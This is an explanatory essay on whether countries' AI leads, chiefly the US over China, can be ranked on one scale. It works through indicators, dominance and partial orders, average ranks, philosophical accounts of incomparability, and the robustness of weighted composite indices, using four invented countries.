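# Whether Countries' AI Leads Can Be Ranked on a Single Scale

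## What it means to say that one country leads another in AI

A country leads another in artificial intelligence (AI) when it is ahead in some respect that matters to whoever makes the comparison. It may have better models (the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants), more of the specialised chips that models run on, more investment in AI firms, more researchers, or wider use of AI in its offices and factories. Politicians, executives and analysts often do not specify which respect they mean and talk of "the AI lead" as a single quantity, usually one that the United States holds over China. They cite this lead in arguments about export controls on chips and about whether American AI companies can slow down without losing it.

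Two 2026 assessments of the gap between US and Chinese AI seem to conflict, but they may both be right because they measured different things. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compared the ratings of each country's best model in March and found that the performance gap "has effectively closed". In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in July how far Chinese firms trail in time, and wrote that China is managing to stay "around 6–8 months behind the United States".

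Anyone who claims that one country leads another in AI needs to specify what they are comparing, the indicator, the date, which firms, machines and people they count toward each country, and the purpose of the comparison. President Donald Trump specified none of these when he said "We're leading China by a lot." PolitiFact's fact-checkers had to supply these details themselves when they examined the remark. They reported that the US led in AI chip production and market control, and that China was strong in its workforce and electricity generation.

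### Dimension, indicator, date and purpose

A *dimension* is one respect in which someone compares countries, such as computing power or business use of AI. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a TIME article, compares the two countries on chips, talent, energy, models and revenue, and quotes the policy researcher Lennart Heim's view that the US is clearly leading "in most metrics". That is a reasonable summary, but it depends on which metrics are counted. China has produced more energy than the US since 2010, and the historian Chris Miller told Ostrovsky that energy is the input to AI on which the US is least competitive. An analyst who leaves energy out, on the ground that chips are what currently hold China back, will rate the US more favorably than one who includes it.

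An *indicator* is a measured quantity used to represent a dimension. For example, the number of notable models a country releases in a year may represent its strength in building models. Most dimensions have several possible indicators, which can rank countries differently. According to Stanford HAI, China leads in AI patents granted, while the US holds the higher-impact patents.

The clearest case of 2026 is Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). The same month, the British and American governments' AI testing centres tried K3 on hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*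 (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models, which are those among the most capable at their time. The results supported both a Chinese lead and a clear Chinese deficit, even though both tests compared the quality of the best public models.

A claim that one country leads in AI needs a date, because model rankings can change within months. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 had dropped to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models.

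Counts for a past year can still change. In mid-April, Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, gave Stanford HAI's count of top models as 50 American and 30 Chinese. The full report, which uses data from 22 April, lists 59 and 35 for 2025, probably because the database's curators keep adding models, including past ones. The ratio between the countries barely changed, but combining one country's figure from the first source with the other's from the second gives the wrong margin.

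Which of these readings matters depends on what the comparison is for. An official worried about cyberattacks has good reason to give the government hacking tests more weight than the front-end coding result, while a company choosing a tool for its web developers has reason to do the opposite. Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, so they may care more about its use in factories than about either result.

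The relevant gap also depends on the purpose of the comparison. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers whether US companies could slow their work on more powerful models without China overtaking them. It argues that the gap to estimate is the one that would exist if the US did slow down, rather than today's. That gap could be smaller or larger than today's, depending on how much Chinese developers rely on American models and chips.

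### Which country a firm, a chip or a researcher counts for

The remaining blank, the country, looks as if it should fill itself. It doesn't, because AI firms hire, build and rent across borders.

Counts of notable AI models depend on how each model is assigned to a country. Stanford HAI looks at where the authors of a model's paper are based and credits the model to each of those countries, so a model with authors in two countries counts twice. Its 2025 figures are 59 for the US, 35 for China, 8 for South Korea and one each for Britain, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong. These add up to 107, although the year's total is 102 models. Epoch AI, the research group that curates the underlying database, lists each model under the country of the organisation that made it in its own comparison of American and Chinese capabilities.

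Neither rule works well for Google, whose AI laboratory DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Stanford HAI attributes 14 notable models of 2025 to Google, including DeepMind's, and only one to the United Kingdom. At least 13 of Google's 14 models therefore did not count toward the UK's total, however much of the work people in London did.

Chips are even harder to assign to a country. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, but it doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Crediting chips to the designer's country puts the US far ahead, while crediting them to the country of manufacture puts Taiwan far ahead.

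A third option is to credit chips to the country where they run, and a fourth is to credit them to the country whose firms use them. These can also give different answers. According to McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House has stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Those chips are American by design and Thai by location, but the model trained on them is Chinese.

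Crediting chips to the countries that use them instead of those that make them could raise China's figure about tenfold. In October Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience that China produces about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access (using chips in other countries over the internet) bring its effective share closer to 40%, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The tenfold increase assumes that both percentages are relative to Nvidia's output, which is unclear for the 40%. It is also only a rough estimate, because both percentages are one speaker's round numbers and smuggled chips are hard to count.

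Which country leads in AI talent also depends on how researchers are counted. The US is home to more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but China produces far more of the top researchers, judging by the authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Many of them go on to work in the US, so they count as American talent by workplace but Chinese talent by origin.

tilmanr and Schaeffer split Chinese model capabilities into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the US, which includes what developers gain by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Heim told Ostrovsky that the performance gap would probably be bigger without distillation. The origin of a capability doesn't matter to a buyer of AI services, but it matters a great deal to a government that is considering cutting off the supply.

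### The United States and China on nine indicators

A *profile* is the list of a country's values on all the dimensions considered. The table below gives recent profiles of the two countries, with one indicator per row. Most figures come from Stanford HAI's report, directly or through Rogelberg's account of it, and newer figures replace them where they exist. The row on use comes from SAN's news article *The US is winning the AI race*, and the row on model performance comes from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

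| Indicator | United States | China | Date | Source | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 | Stanford HAI | US |
| Notable models released | 59 | 35 | 2025 | Stanford HAI | US |
| Performance of the best model | about 3% higher | about 3% lower | October 2026 | China Daily | US |
| AI chips, by home country of the maker (Nvidia = 100) | 100 | about 4 | October 2026 | The Harvard Crimson | US |
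| Data centres | 5,427 | 449 | 2025 | Stanford HAI | US |
| Share of citations to AI publications | 12.6% | 20.6% | 2024 | Rogelberg | China |
| AI patents granted | fewer | most in the world | 2026 report | Stanford HAI | China |
| Industrial robots installed | 34,200 | over 295,000 | reported April 2026 | Rogelberg | China |
| Manufacturers' use of AI | a little over a third | 67% | undated | SAN | China |

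The US leads on five rows and China on four, but this count is not a sound overall score because chips and data centres both represent computing power. Without the data centres row, each country would lead on four.

Dropping the data-centre counts would also be defensible. China has fewer data centres than Germany (529) or Britain (523), which is hard to reconcile with its 35 notable models when they have one or none. Stanford HAI warns that the count ignores the facilities' size, computing capacity and utilisation. The chips row is much stronger evidence of the US lead in computing power, although, as the last section explained, it counts chips by maker and so leaves out those that Chinese firms rent or smuggle.

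The investment row leaves out state money. Stanford HAI thinks the figure likely understates China's spending, because the Chinese government also invests through guidance funds. The United States probably still ranks above China, because China's state spending on AI would have to exceed America's by about $273 billion a year for the two to be level.

The gap in model performance is much smaller. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record, but Stanford HAI had already put it at 2.7% in March, so the two almost certainly used different measures. Both put the best American model ahead.

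The robot figures favor China by nearly nine to one, a gap too large for any plausible error to reverse. But they may not belong in a table about AI, since an arm that repeats one programmed weld counts as much as one that a vision model steers. The row on manufacturers' use is the weakest of the nine, because the US entry is calculated from SAN's description of China's 67% as "nearly double", apparently compared with the American rate.

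Manufacturing is also where one would expect China to look best, so the row is a poor guide to AI use across the whole economy. Stanford HAI reports that 28.3% of Americans use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). That ranks the US 24th in the world, well behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 64%, even though its private AI investment is more than 23 times China's.

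### Four invented countries

Real profiles are hard to calculate with because the units differ from row to row, some entries are words, and every number is disputed. The later calculations therefore use four invented countries, each scored from 0 to 100 on three dimensions: the quality of its models, its computing power, and the use of AI by its people and businesses. Higher scores are better.

| Country | Models | Computing power | Use |
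|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 30 | 20 | 90 |

Each country's profile lists its scores for models, computing power and use, in that order. Country A's profile is (90, 80, 60). It builds the best models and has the most computing power, but its people and firms are only moderate users. B is weaker than A at building AI but uses it more. C is middling or worse on all three measures. D builds little but uses AI the most, roughly like Singapore, which had one notable model in 2025. We assume that the scores are exact and that the indicators, the dates and each firm's country are settled, so any remaining difficulty in ranking the four countries cannot come from bad data.

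The usual way to turn such profiles into a ranking is a *composite index*, a single number computed from several indicators. The simplest is the plain average, which gives A a score of (90 + 80 + 60) / 3, or about 76.7, B about 66.7, C 50 and D about 46.7. D comes last even though it is the heaviest user of AI among the four.

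## Comparing countries without weights: dominance and partial orders

The plain average puts D last because it trades the dimensions off one for one, so a country 30 points behind on models can make up the deficit with 30 extra points on use. Anyone who takes the average chooses that exchange rate, and the four profiles give no reason to prefer it to any other. A more cautious analyst can avoid exchange rates by ranking one country above another only when the other does not score higher on any dimension. The resulting rankings are hard to dispute, but there are few of them.

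### Dominance among the four countries

One profile *dominates* another when it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Country A dominates C because it scores 90 to C's 60 on models, 80 to 40 on computing power and 60 to 50 on use. B also dominates C. Two different profiles are *incomparable* when neither dominates the other. The countries in every other pair are incomparable because each leads on at least one dimension.

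| Pair | Ahead on models | Ahead on computing power | Ahead on use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B | incomparable |
| A and C | A | A | A | A dominates |
| A and D | A | A | D | incomparable |
| B and C | B | B | B | B dominates |
| B and D | B | B | D | incomparable |
| C and D | C | C | D | incomparable |

Dominance therefore ranks two of the six pairs. D is in three of the four unranked pairs because it has the highest score on use and the lowest on everything else.

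The relation "is at least as high on every dimension" is an example of a *partial order*, which is any relation with three properties. It is reflexive: every profile is at least as high as itself. It is antisymmetric: if two profiles are each at least as high as the other, they are the same profile. And it is transitive: if X is at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as high as Z. A *total order* has one more property, which is that in every pair at least one item is at least as high as the other. As Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a set of lecture notes, point out, this is the only difference between the two. (Strictly, the partial order holds among profiles. Two countries could share a profile, and they would then be tied without being the same country.)

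Dominance is always transitive, but comparing countries by the number of rows on which each leads, as one might with the five American and four Chinese rows in the earlier table, can produce a cycle. For example, suppose three countries have the profiles P (30, 20, 10), Q (20, 10, 30) and R (10, 30, 20). P beats Q on two of the three dimensions, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Mwafise's survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* makes the same observation about sports teams, where A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

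A *Hasse diagram*, named after the mathematician Helmut Hasse, is a picture of a partial order. Higher items go further up the page, and a line joins two items when one dominates the other and no third item lies between them. For the four countries it looks like this:

```
A     B     D
 \   /
  \ /
   C
```

One country dominates another if a path of lines runs downwards all the way from the first to the second. The only path from A to B goes down to C and then up again, so neither ranks above the other. D has no lines, so it can't be ranked against any other country.

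### Unbeaten countries and countries ahead of everyone

A *greatest* element of a partial order is ahead of every other item, while a *maximal* element has no other item ahead of it. In a total order these are the same, which may be why people so easily infer "we are ahead of everybody" from "nobody is ahead of us". In the example, A, B and D are all maximal, and there is no greatest element. D is also *minimal*, meaning it is ahead of no other item.

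Being maximal is a weak distinction. Emmerich and Deutz note that every finite set has at least one maximal element, so some country is always undominated. A country is maximal if it alone has the highest score on any one dimension, as D does. Similarly, the United States cannot dominate the United Arab Emirates once use of generative AI is included, because a larger share of people use it in the Emirates. The US is therefore not ahead in every respect, but very few people would conclude that the Emirates rival it in AI.

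A maximal country, meaning one that no other country dominates, can still have a serious weakness, and a composite index can hide it. A 2022 review, *Partial Order as Decision Support between Statistics and Multicriteria Decision Analyses*, compares nations on three indicators of child well-being and finds that Ireland, Germany and France are all maximal. Ireland does well on two of the indicators but very badly on the third. Yet it ranks first on all three composite scores that the review tries, so an official who saw only those scores would have no reason to act on the third indicator.

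### What rescaling and extra dimensions change

Dominance depends only on which country is ahead on each dimension, so replacing any indicator with another scale that keeps its order leaves the partial order unchanged. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) point out in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that this makes dominance suitable for indicators that only rank countries or whose units cannot be compared with each other.

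Unlike dominance, the ranking by plain average can change when a measure is rescaled. Suppose an analyst squares each country's score for use and divides by 100, which keeps the scores between 0 and 100 and in the same order. The scores for use become 36 for A, 64 for B, 25 for C and 81 for D. The plain averages become 68.7, 61.3, 41.7 and 43.7, so D moves ahead of C. A and B still dominate C, and D is still incomparable with the other three.

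Private investment is a real example of this. The US leads China 23-fold in dollars, but the lead shrinks to 11.5 against 10.1 in base-10 logarithms. An average would be very sensitive to which scale is used, but dominance depends only on which country is ahead, and the US is ahead on both.

Adding dimensions has a one-way effect. If A is ahead of B on models and B is ahead of A on use, then no third, fourth or fortieth dimension can undo either fact. An incomparable pair therefore stays incomparable when the list grows, as Emmerich and Deutz explain. A new dimension can only leave the existing rankings alone or destroy some of them. (Tied countries are the exception, since a new dimension can separate two identical profiles.)

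Showing that one country dominates another on nine indicators takes nine correct comparisons, but showing that they are incomparable takes only two, one in each direction. The United States is far ahead of China on private investment, and China is ahead on citations to AI publications. If both indicators belong in the comparison, neither country dominates the other, even if the other seven rows of the earlier table are wrong. Better data on those rows would not produce a ranking, so the analyst would have to remove rows or merge them into a composite.

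Listing the same dimension twice does not affect dominance, so the double counting that inflated the American total in the earlier tally of rows is not a problem here. Two indicators for one dimension cause a problem only when they disagree, because each can then block a ranking.

### How often dominance ranks a pair

Suppose that the dimensions are independent, so that a country's position on one gives no clue to its position on another, and that there are no ties. For any two countries X and Y, the chance that X is ahead on a given dimension is 1/2. With d dimensions, the chance that X is ahead on all of them is (1/2)^d, and the chance that Y is ahead on all of them is the same. One of the two dominates the other with probability

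2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

If the dimensions are unrelated, dominance can be expected to rank 50% of country pairs on two dimensions, 25% on three and under 1% on eight. In the example, which has three dimensions and six pairs, dominance ranks two pairs, compared with an expected 1.5.

Real indicators are seldom independent. For two dimensions without ties, dominance ranks exactly the pairs of countries that both dimensions put in the same order. *Kendall's tau*, a measure of how far two rankings agree, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The two shares add up to 1, so dominance ranks a share of (1 + tau) / 2. This is every pair when tau is 1, the 50% above when tau is 0, and no pairs when tau is −1.

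In the example, models and computing power both put the four countries in the order A, B, C, D. Their tau is 1, so these two dimensions alone would rank all six pairs. The order on use is D, B, A, C, which agrees with the order on models for two pairs and disagrees for four. This gives a tau of (2 − 4) / 6, or −1/3, and a ranked share of 1/3, the same two pairs out of six that all three dimensions rank together. Computing power therefore doesn't change the partial order, and all the incomparability comes from use.

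With more than two dimensions, the taus no longer determine the share of country pairs that can be ranked, but they do limit it. Adding a dimension never makes two incomparable countries comparable, so the share for the whole list cannot exceed the share for any two dimensions on it. If any two indicators have a tau of −1/3, the share is at most a third.

Panahbehagh, Bruggemann and Salehi (2020) face this problem in *Sampling of multiple variables based on partial order set theory* and suggest multiplying some variables by −1 to make the correlations positive. That is reasonable for drawing an efficient sample, but in a comparison of countries it would mean counting low use of AI as an achievement.

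The best evidence on real countries comes from outside AI. Foster and colleagues examined 2004 data for 177 countries from the Human Development Index, a United Nations composite that at the time gave equal weight to health, education and standard of living. One country dominated the other in 69.7% of pairs, far above the 25% expected if the three dimensions were independent, because countries with good health also tend to be rich and well schooled.

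Among the ten highest-scoring countries, though, dominance ranked only 4 of the 45 pairs, about 9%. Norway, which came first, dominated just one of the other nine, the Netherlands.

This pattern is probably common outside human development too, because countries at the top of an index have nearly equal totals. A country that is ahead of its neighbour on one dimension is therefore usually behind on another. Dominance is thus most useful for comparing strong countries with weak ones, but arguments about the AI lead are mostly about the strongest two.

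### Average rank: a full ranking without weights?

Some users need every country in a single list. A *linear extension* is a total order that keeps all the rankings in a partial order and fills in the rest. Every partial order has at least one. In the example, C must come after both A and B, and D can go anywhere, which leaves eight possibilities (best country first):

- A, B, C, D
- A, B, D, C
- A, D, B, C
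- D, A, B, C
- B, A, C, D
- B, A, D, C
- B, D, A, C
- D, B, A, C

The *average rank* of a country is its mean position over all the linear extensions. *An efficient data structure for counting all linear extensions of a poset* (2017) gives the formal definition. A's positions in the eight lists are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 15, so its average rank is 15/8.

| Country | Average rank | Place by average rank | Place by plain average |
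|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.875 | joint 1st | 1st |
| B | 1.875 | joint 1st | 2nd |
| D | 2.5 | 3rd | 4th |
| C | 3.75 | 4th | 3rd |

Listing the extensions soon becomes impractical, since ten countries that are all incomparable with one another have 10!, or 3,628,800, of them. *An efficient data structure* avoids the full list by grouping the extensions by which item comes last. In the example, C is last in six extensions, where A's average position is 2, and D is last in two, where A's average position is 1.5. Weighting these averages by 6/8 and 2/8 gives 1.875 again. The same step then applies to each smaller set left after the last item is removed. For large sets, Panahbehagh and colleagues recommend approximations.

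Brüggemann and Patil, whose 2011 textbook applies partial orders to environmental and social indicators, write that average rank puts all the items in a single order and that nobody has to assume indicator weights to get it. The method doesn't require anyone to choose weights for models or use, but it relies on other assumptions that are not obviously weaker.

First, it counts all eight orders equally, though some are much harder to justify from the scores than others. For example, no weighted average of the scores in the table produces the order D, A, B, C, because D ranks ahead of A only if use gets more than two thirds of the total weight, and A ranks ahead of B only if use gets less than 60%. If the scores convey only order, the sizes of the gaps are meaningless and all eight orders remain possible, but they are not necessarily equally likely.

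Average rank also ignores how far ahead a country is. If A's score for models fell from 90 to 71 and its score for computing power from 80 to 51, A would still be ahead of B and C on both. Its average rank would stay at 1.875, level with B, but its plain average would fall from 76.7 to 60.7, below B's 66.7. This is a serious loss of information in a comparison of AI capabilities, because a country with slightly more computing power than its rival gets the same credit as one with ten times as much.

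The most awkward feature of average ranks is that a third country can decide which of two others comes out ahead. Suppose we add a country E with the profile (80, 60, 55). A dominates E, B is incomparable with it, and E dominates C. The five countries now have 15 linear extensions, and the average ranks are 1.6 for A, 2.4 for B, 3 for D, 3.2 for E and 4.8 for C. A has moved ahead of B even though neither profile has changed. In a list of only two incomparable countries, such as the US and China, each has an average rank of 1.5. In a longer list, their average ranks depend largely on how many of the other countries each one dominates, and so on which countries the analyst includes.

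Average rank can still be used to check a weighted ranking. Brüggemann and Patil compared UNICEF's composite ranking of 21 nations on child development with a ranking they derived from the partial order alone. The two largely agreed, though they put some pairs of countries in opposite order. This is mildly reassuring about UNICEF's weights, but not about its choice of indicators, since both rankings use the same six.

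For the four countries, the range of possible places is more informative than the average place. A and B can each come first, second or third, C can come third or fourth, and D can come anywhere from first to fourth.

### Tied, unknown or incomparable

Dominance gives no ranking when each country scores higher than the other on some dimension, even if the overall leader seems clear. A country with the profile (99, 99, 49) is incomparable with C, whose profile is (60, 40, 50), because C is one point ahead on use. Most people would still say that the first country leads C in AI overall. When an analyst declines to rank two countries overall, it helps to know whether they are exactly level, one leads but the analyst doesn't know which, or neither leads and they are not level either.

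Ignorance is the easiest of these to recognise, because better information would remove it. For example, a good count of smuggled and rented chips would show whether China's effective supply of chips is 4% or 40% of Nvidia's output. Better information would not help compare A and B, since their scores are exact by assumption.

Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to tell a tie from incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with a case from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. The improved legal career does not seem better, so the original two were not equal.

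The same test works on countries. Suppose country A scores 90 for models, and let A+ be the same country with a score of 91. Anyone who thinks A and B are exactly level overall has to accept that A+ leads B. Most people who could not rank A and B will also struggle to rank A+ and B, so they did not see A and B as tied.

The small-improvement argument depends on the judgement that A+ does not lead B, which critics dispute. Some hold that the careers, or the countries, have a definite order that people are unable to see. In that case people hesitate over A+ because, again, they do not know enough, this time about how much each dimension matters. Others argue from language that a comparative such as "better" or "further ahead" always applies in one direction or the other. Supporters can answer that, for something like the AI lead, it is hard to see what would make one exchange rate between models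 and use the true one.

Even if the argument succeeds, A and B may still be comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) rejects the assumption that one of two comparable things must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. She proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*, and illustrates it with the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

Chang argues that such things are comparable after all. Suppose we lower A's scores one point at a time, first on models from 90 to 70 and then on computing power from 80 to 50. After fifty steps the profile is (70, 50, 60), which B dominates, so it is comparable with B. Chang holds that, between very different things, a small difference in a single respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. Reversing the steps one at a time therefore preserves comparability, so A must be comparable with B too. Since A is neither ahead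 of B, behind it nor level with it, the two are on a par.

This chain of small steps resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang acknowledges the resemblance and argues that it is misleading, but several critics are unconvinced. Dominance violates Chang's principle, because lowering one score by a single point, from (70, 51, 60) to (70, 50, 60), makes a profile that was incomparable with B comparable with it. So the principle can hold only for an overall comparison that draws on more than the two lists of scores.

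Because of parity, the definition of dominance also has to say that the dominant country is "at least as high" on every dimension, rather than "not behind" on any. The two wordings mean the same thing when scores are exact, but a dimension may be hard to score. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding but fell well short of them at hacking, so the Chinese and American models might have been on a par in quality, with neither side behind. Hedden, who studies the matching principle in ethics, shows that the "not worse" wording leads to circular rankings when some things are on a par.

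The philosopher John Broome explains hard comparisons as vague ones. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs does not settle the matter. Whether A leads B may be borderline in the same way. If so, "A leads B" is neither true nor false, whereas someone who believes in real incomparability thinks it is false.

Broome used to rely on a *collapsing principle*. Roughly, if Y definitely does not lead X, and it is not definite that X does not lead Y, then X definitely leads Y. This would rule out a zone of real incomparability with vague boundaries. At such a boundary, Y would definitely not lead X and it would be borderline whether X leads Y, so the principle would make X's lead definite.

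Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* refutes the principle with an example about countries. In it, a tourist prefers large countries to ones that are not large, and has no other preference about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which is true only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, a contradiction.

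Broome accepts the counterexample in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022, edited by Andersson and Herlitz) but still defends the vagueness view on other grounds. Elson also defends the view, without using the collapsing principle, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

Vagueness seems the most plausible of these accounts for AI leads. People use the phrase "the AI lead" without having settled how much models, chips and use count towards it, and they could settle this in many ways. Broome uses a theory on which a vague statement is definitely true only if it is true on every way of making it precise. If each choice of weights is one way of making "leads" precise, then a country definitely leads another when it is at least level under every choice and ahead under some. Foster and colleagues prove that this condition is the same as dominance. A therefore definitely leads C, but whether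 A leads B has no answer until somebody states the weights, which makes the claim clear enough for others to check.

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes *tentative* incompleteness, where a pair is unranked for now but may be ranked with more information or thought, from *assertive* incompleteness, where the pair is judged impossible to rank. The missing chip counts make for tentative incompleteness, so it is sensible to wait for better numbers. Someone who has seen exact scores for A and B and still holds that neither leads is asserting incompleteness, and more research into the scores would not resolve it.

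In either case, decisions often cannot wait. Sen holds that a rational chooser needs only a maximal option, one that no available alternative is better than, and need not claim that it is the best. A government choosing a country to partner with on AI could reasonably pick A, B or D, but not C. Sen (2018) also argues in *The importance of incompleteness* that the theory of choice should make room for incomplete rankings.

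### When one trivial indicator blocks a ranking

An obvious objection to dominance is that any single indicator can prevent one country from ranking above another. Suppose we add a fourth column to the example, the number of AI conferences each country hosted last year: 11 for A, 11 for B, 12 for C and 9 for D. C now leads A and B on one indicator, so neither ranks above C any longer, and dominance ranks none of the six pairs. A loses its ranking above C because C hosted one more conference, even though A leads C by 30, 40 and 10 points on the other three indicators.

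The simplest remedy is to delete the trivial indicator. This is often right, but it is a judgement about weights, because calling an indicator trivial means that a lead on it should count for little or nothing compared with a lead on models. Dominance avoids weights only after someone has chosen the indicators, and that choice gives every omitted indicator a weight of zero.

Another remedy is to ignore small differences. If the analyst treats scores within five points of each other as level, then 60 is level with 64 and 64 with 68, but 60 is not level with 68. The comparison is no longer transitive, so it does not give a partial order. Sorting the scores into ten-point bands avoids this, because countries in the same band are tied. But a small difference can still block dominance if it crosses the boundary between two bands. The country with the profile (99, 99, 49) would still not dominate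 C, since 49 and 50 fall into different bands.

Analysts can also measure how much each indicator affects the partial order. Panahbehagh and colleagues describe a procedure from Brüggemann and Patil's book that orders the indicators by influence, adds them one at a time, and ignores the last ones as fine tuning. This identifies the indicators that prevent countries from being ranked, but it does not determine which of those indicators are trivial.

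In the example with conferences, a simple way to measure a column's influence is to delete it and count the rankings that appear. Deleting use produces four rankings and deleting conferences produces two. Deleting either models or computing power produces none, because the one that remains still prevents the same rankings. The procedure would therefore keep use and conferences first and treat models and computing power as refinements. On use and conferences alone, B dominates A, even though A has the best models and the most computing power.

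The conference column can block a ranking only because dominance allows for the possibility that conferences are all that matters, which hardly anyone believes. An analyst who is unsure of the right weights may still be confident that conferences deserve less than, say, a tenth of the total weight and models at least a fifth. These loose limits are enough to rank A above C again.

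## Weights: which rankings survive when they change

To set limits like these, an analyst has to know what a weight does. Most composite indices are *weighted sums*. The analyst multiplies each country's score on each dimension by that dimension's weight and adds up the results. If models, computing power and use have the weights w1, w2 and w3, a country with the profile (x1, x2, x3) scores

w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + w3 × x3.

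No weight is negative and together they add up to 1. The plain average is the weighted sum in which each weight is 1/3.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose a ministry gives models a weight of 0.5, computing power 0.3 and use 0.2. A country that loses one point on models can then make up the loss with 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 extra points on use. The ministry may have meant only that models matter most, but it has committed itself to that rate. Because the importance of use is hard to judge in the abstract, the ministry could instead ask how many points of use it would give up for one more point on models, which is at least a definite question.

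Most people who set or read weights think of them as measures of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a common procedure in which each expert gets 100 tokens and gives more of them to the indicators they consider more important. But an indicator's influence on the final scores also depends on how widely it varies and which other indicators it is correlated with.

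The paper's example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a third of the weight on each. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 7/9 of the variation in the overall rating, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for teaching and administration, which must be a slip, since its general formula gives 1/9.) The dean can fix this by rescaling the three scores to have the same variance. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, each has nearly three times the influence of publications, measured by squared correlation with the overall rating, even though the weights are still equal.

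The same thing happens with the four invented countries. Under equal weights, the squared correlation between a dimension and the average is 0.83 for models, 0.89 for computing power and only 0.05 for use. Use has almost no influence on the result, despite having a third of the weight. Models and computing power put the countries in the same order, so their effects on the average add up. Use tends to run in the opposite direction, and the other two dimensions mostly offset its effect.

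In real league tables too, an indicator's weight can differ from its influence on the total. In the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% and the opinion of recruiters had 10%. Paruolo and colleagues estimated that variation in the total would fall, on average, by about 20% if the teacher ratio were the same everywhere, and by 54% if recruiters' opinions were. Adjusting the weights often cannot fix such a mismatch. When the researchers calculated the weights that would give each indicator its stated importance, the solution in many cases included negative weights.

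A weighted sum can still use a reasonable exchange rate between dimensions even if one of them then has little influence on the order. But a published weight of 20% is less informative than readers usually think.

### Winning under every weighting

Any particular exchange rate can be disputed, so it is useful to know which rankings hold at every rate. These are exactly the rankings that dominance gives, as Foster and colleagues prove in two steps for any two countries X and Y.

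First, suppose X scores at least as high as Y on every dimension. The difference between their totals is the sum of w × (x − y) over all dimensions. None of the weights or differences is negative, so the sum cannot be negative.

Second, suppose X scores at least as high under every weighting. One weighting puts all the weight on models, which makes each country's total equal to its score for models, so X must be at least as high on models. The same argument applies to each of the other dimensions.

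The second step holds even if the analyst excludes weightings that put everything on one dimension, which nobody seriously proposes. If Y is ahead of X on use, even by a point, Y also wins when use gets 99.9% or 99.9999% of the weight and the other dimensions share the rest. To rank more pairs, the analyst has to rule out many less extreme weightings as well.

A ranking of two countries is a *robust comparison* if no weighting within a stated set reverses it. If the set contains every possible weighting, Foster and colleagues call the comparison fully robust. Countries A and B both lead C under every possible weighting. The other pairwise rankings of the four countries depend on the weights, some far more than others.

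### How far the weights have to move

Country A beats B by 10 points under equal weights, and B's biggest advantage is on use, where it leads by 20. Suppose the analyst takes a share e of the total weight away from the three dimensions in proportion and gives it all to use. A's lead becomes

(1 − e) × 10 − e × 20,

which reaches zero when e is 10/30, or one third. Moving the same share to any other dimension would hurt A less, since use is where B has its largest advantage. So if less than a third of the weight moves, A stays ahead wherever it goes.

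Foster and colleagues use this breaking point as their measure of robustness, r = margin / (margin + contrary gap). The margin is how far the leader is ahead at the starting weights, and the contrary gap is the most by which the trailing country is ahead on any single dimension. If there is no contrary gap, r is 1.

| Ranking under equal weights | Margin | Largest contrary gap | r | Weight on use at which the order flips, other two equal |
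|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 26.7 | none | 1 | never |
| B over C | 16.7 | none | 1 | never |
| B over D | 20 | 10 | 2/3 | 7/9 |
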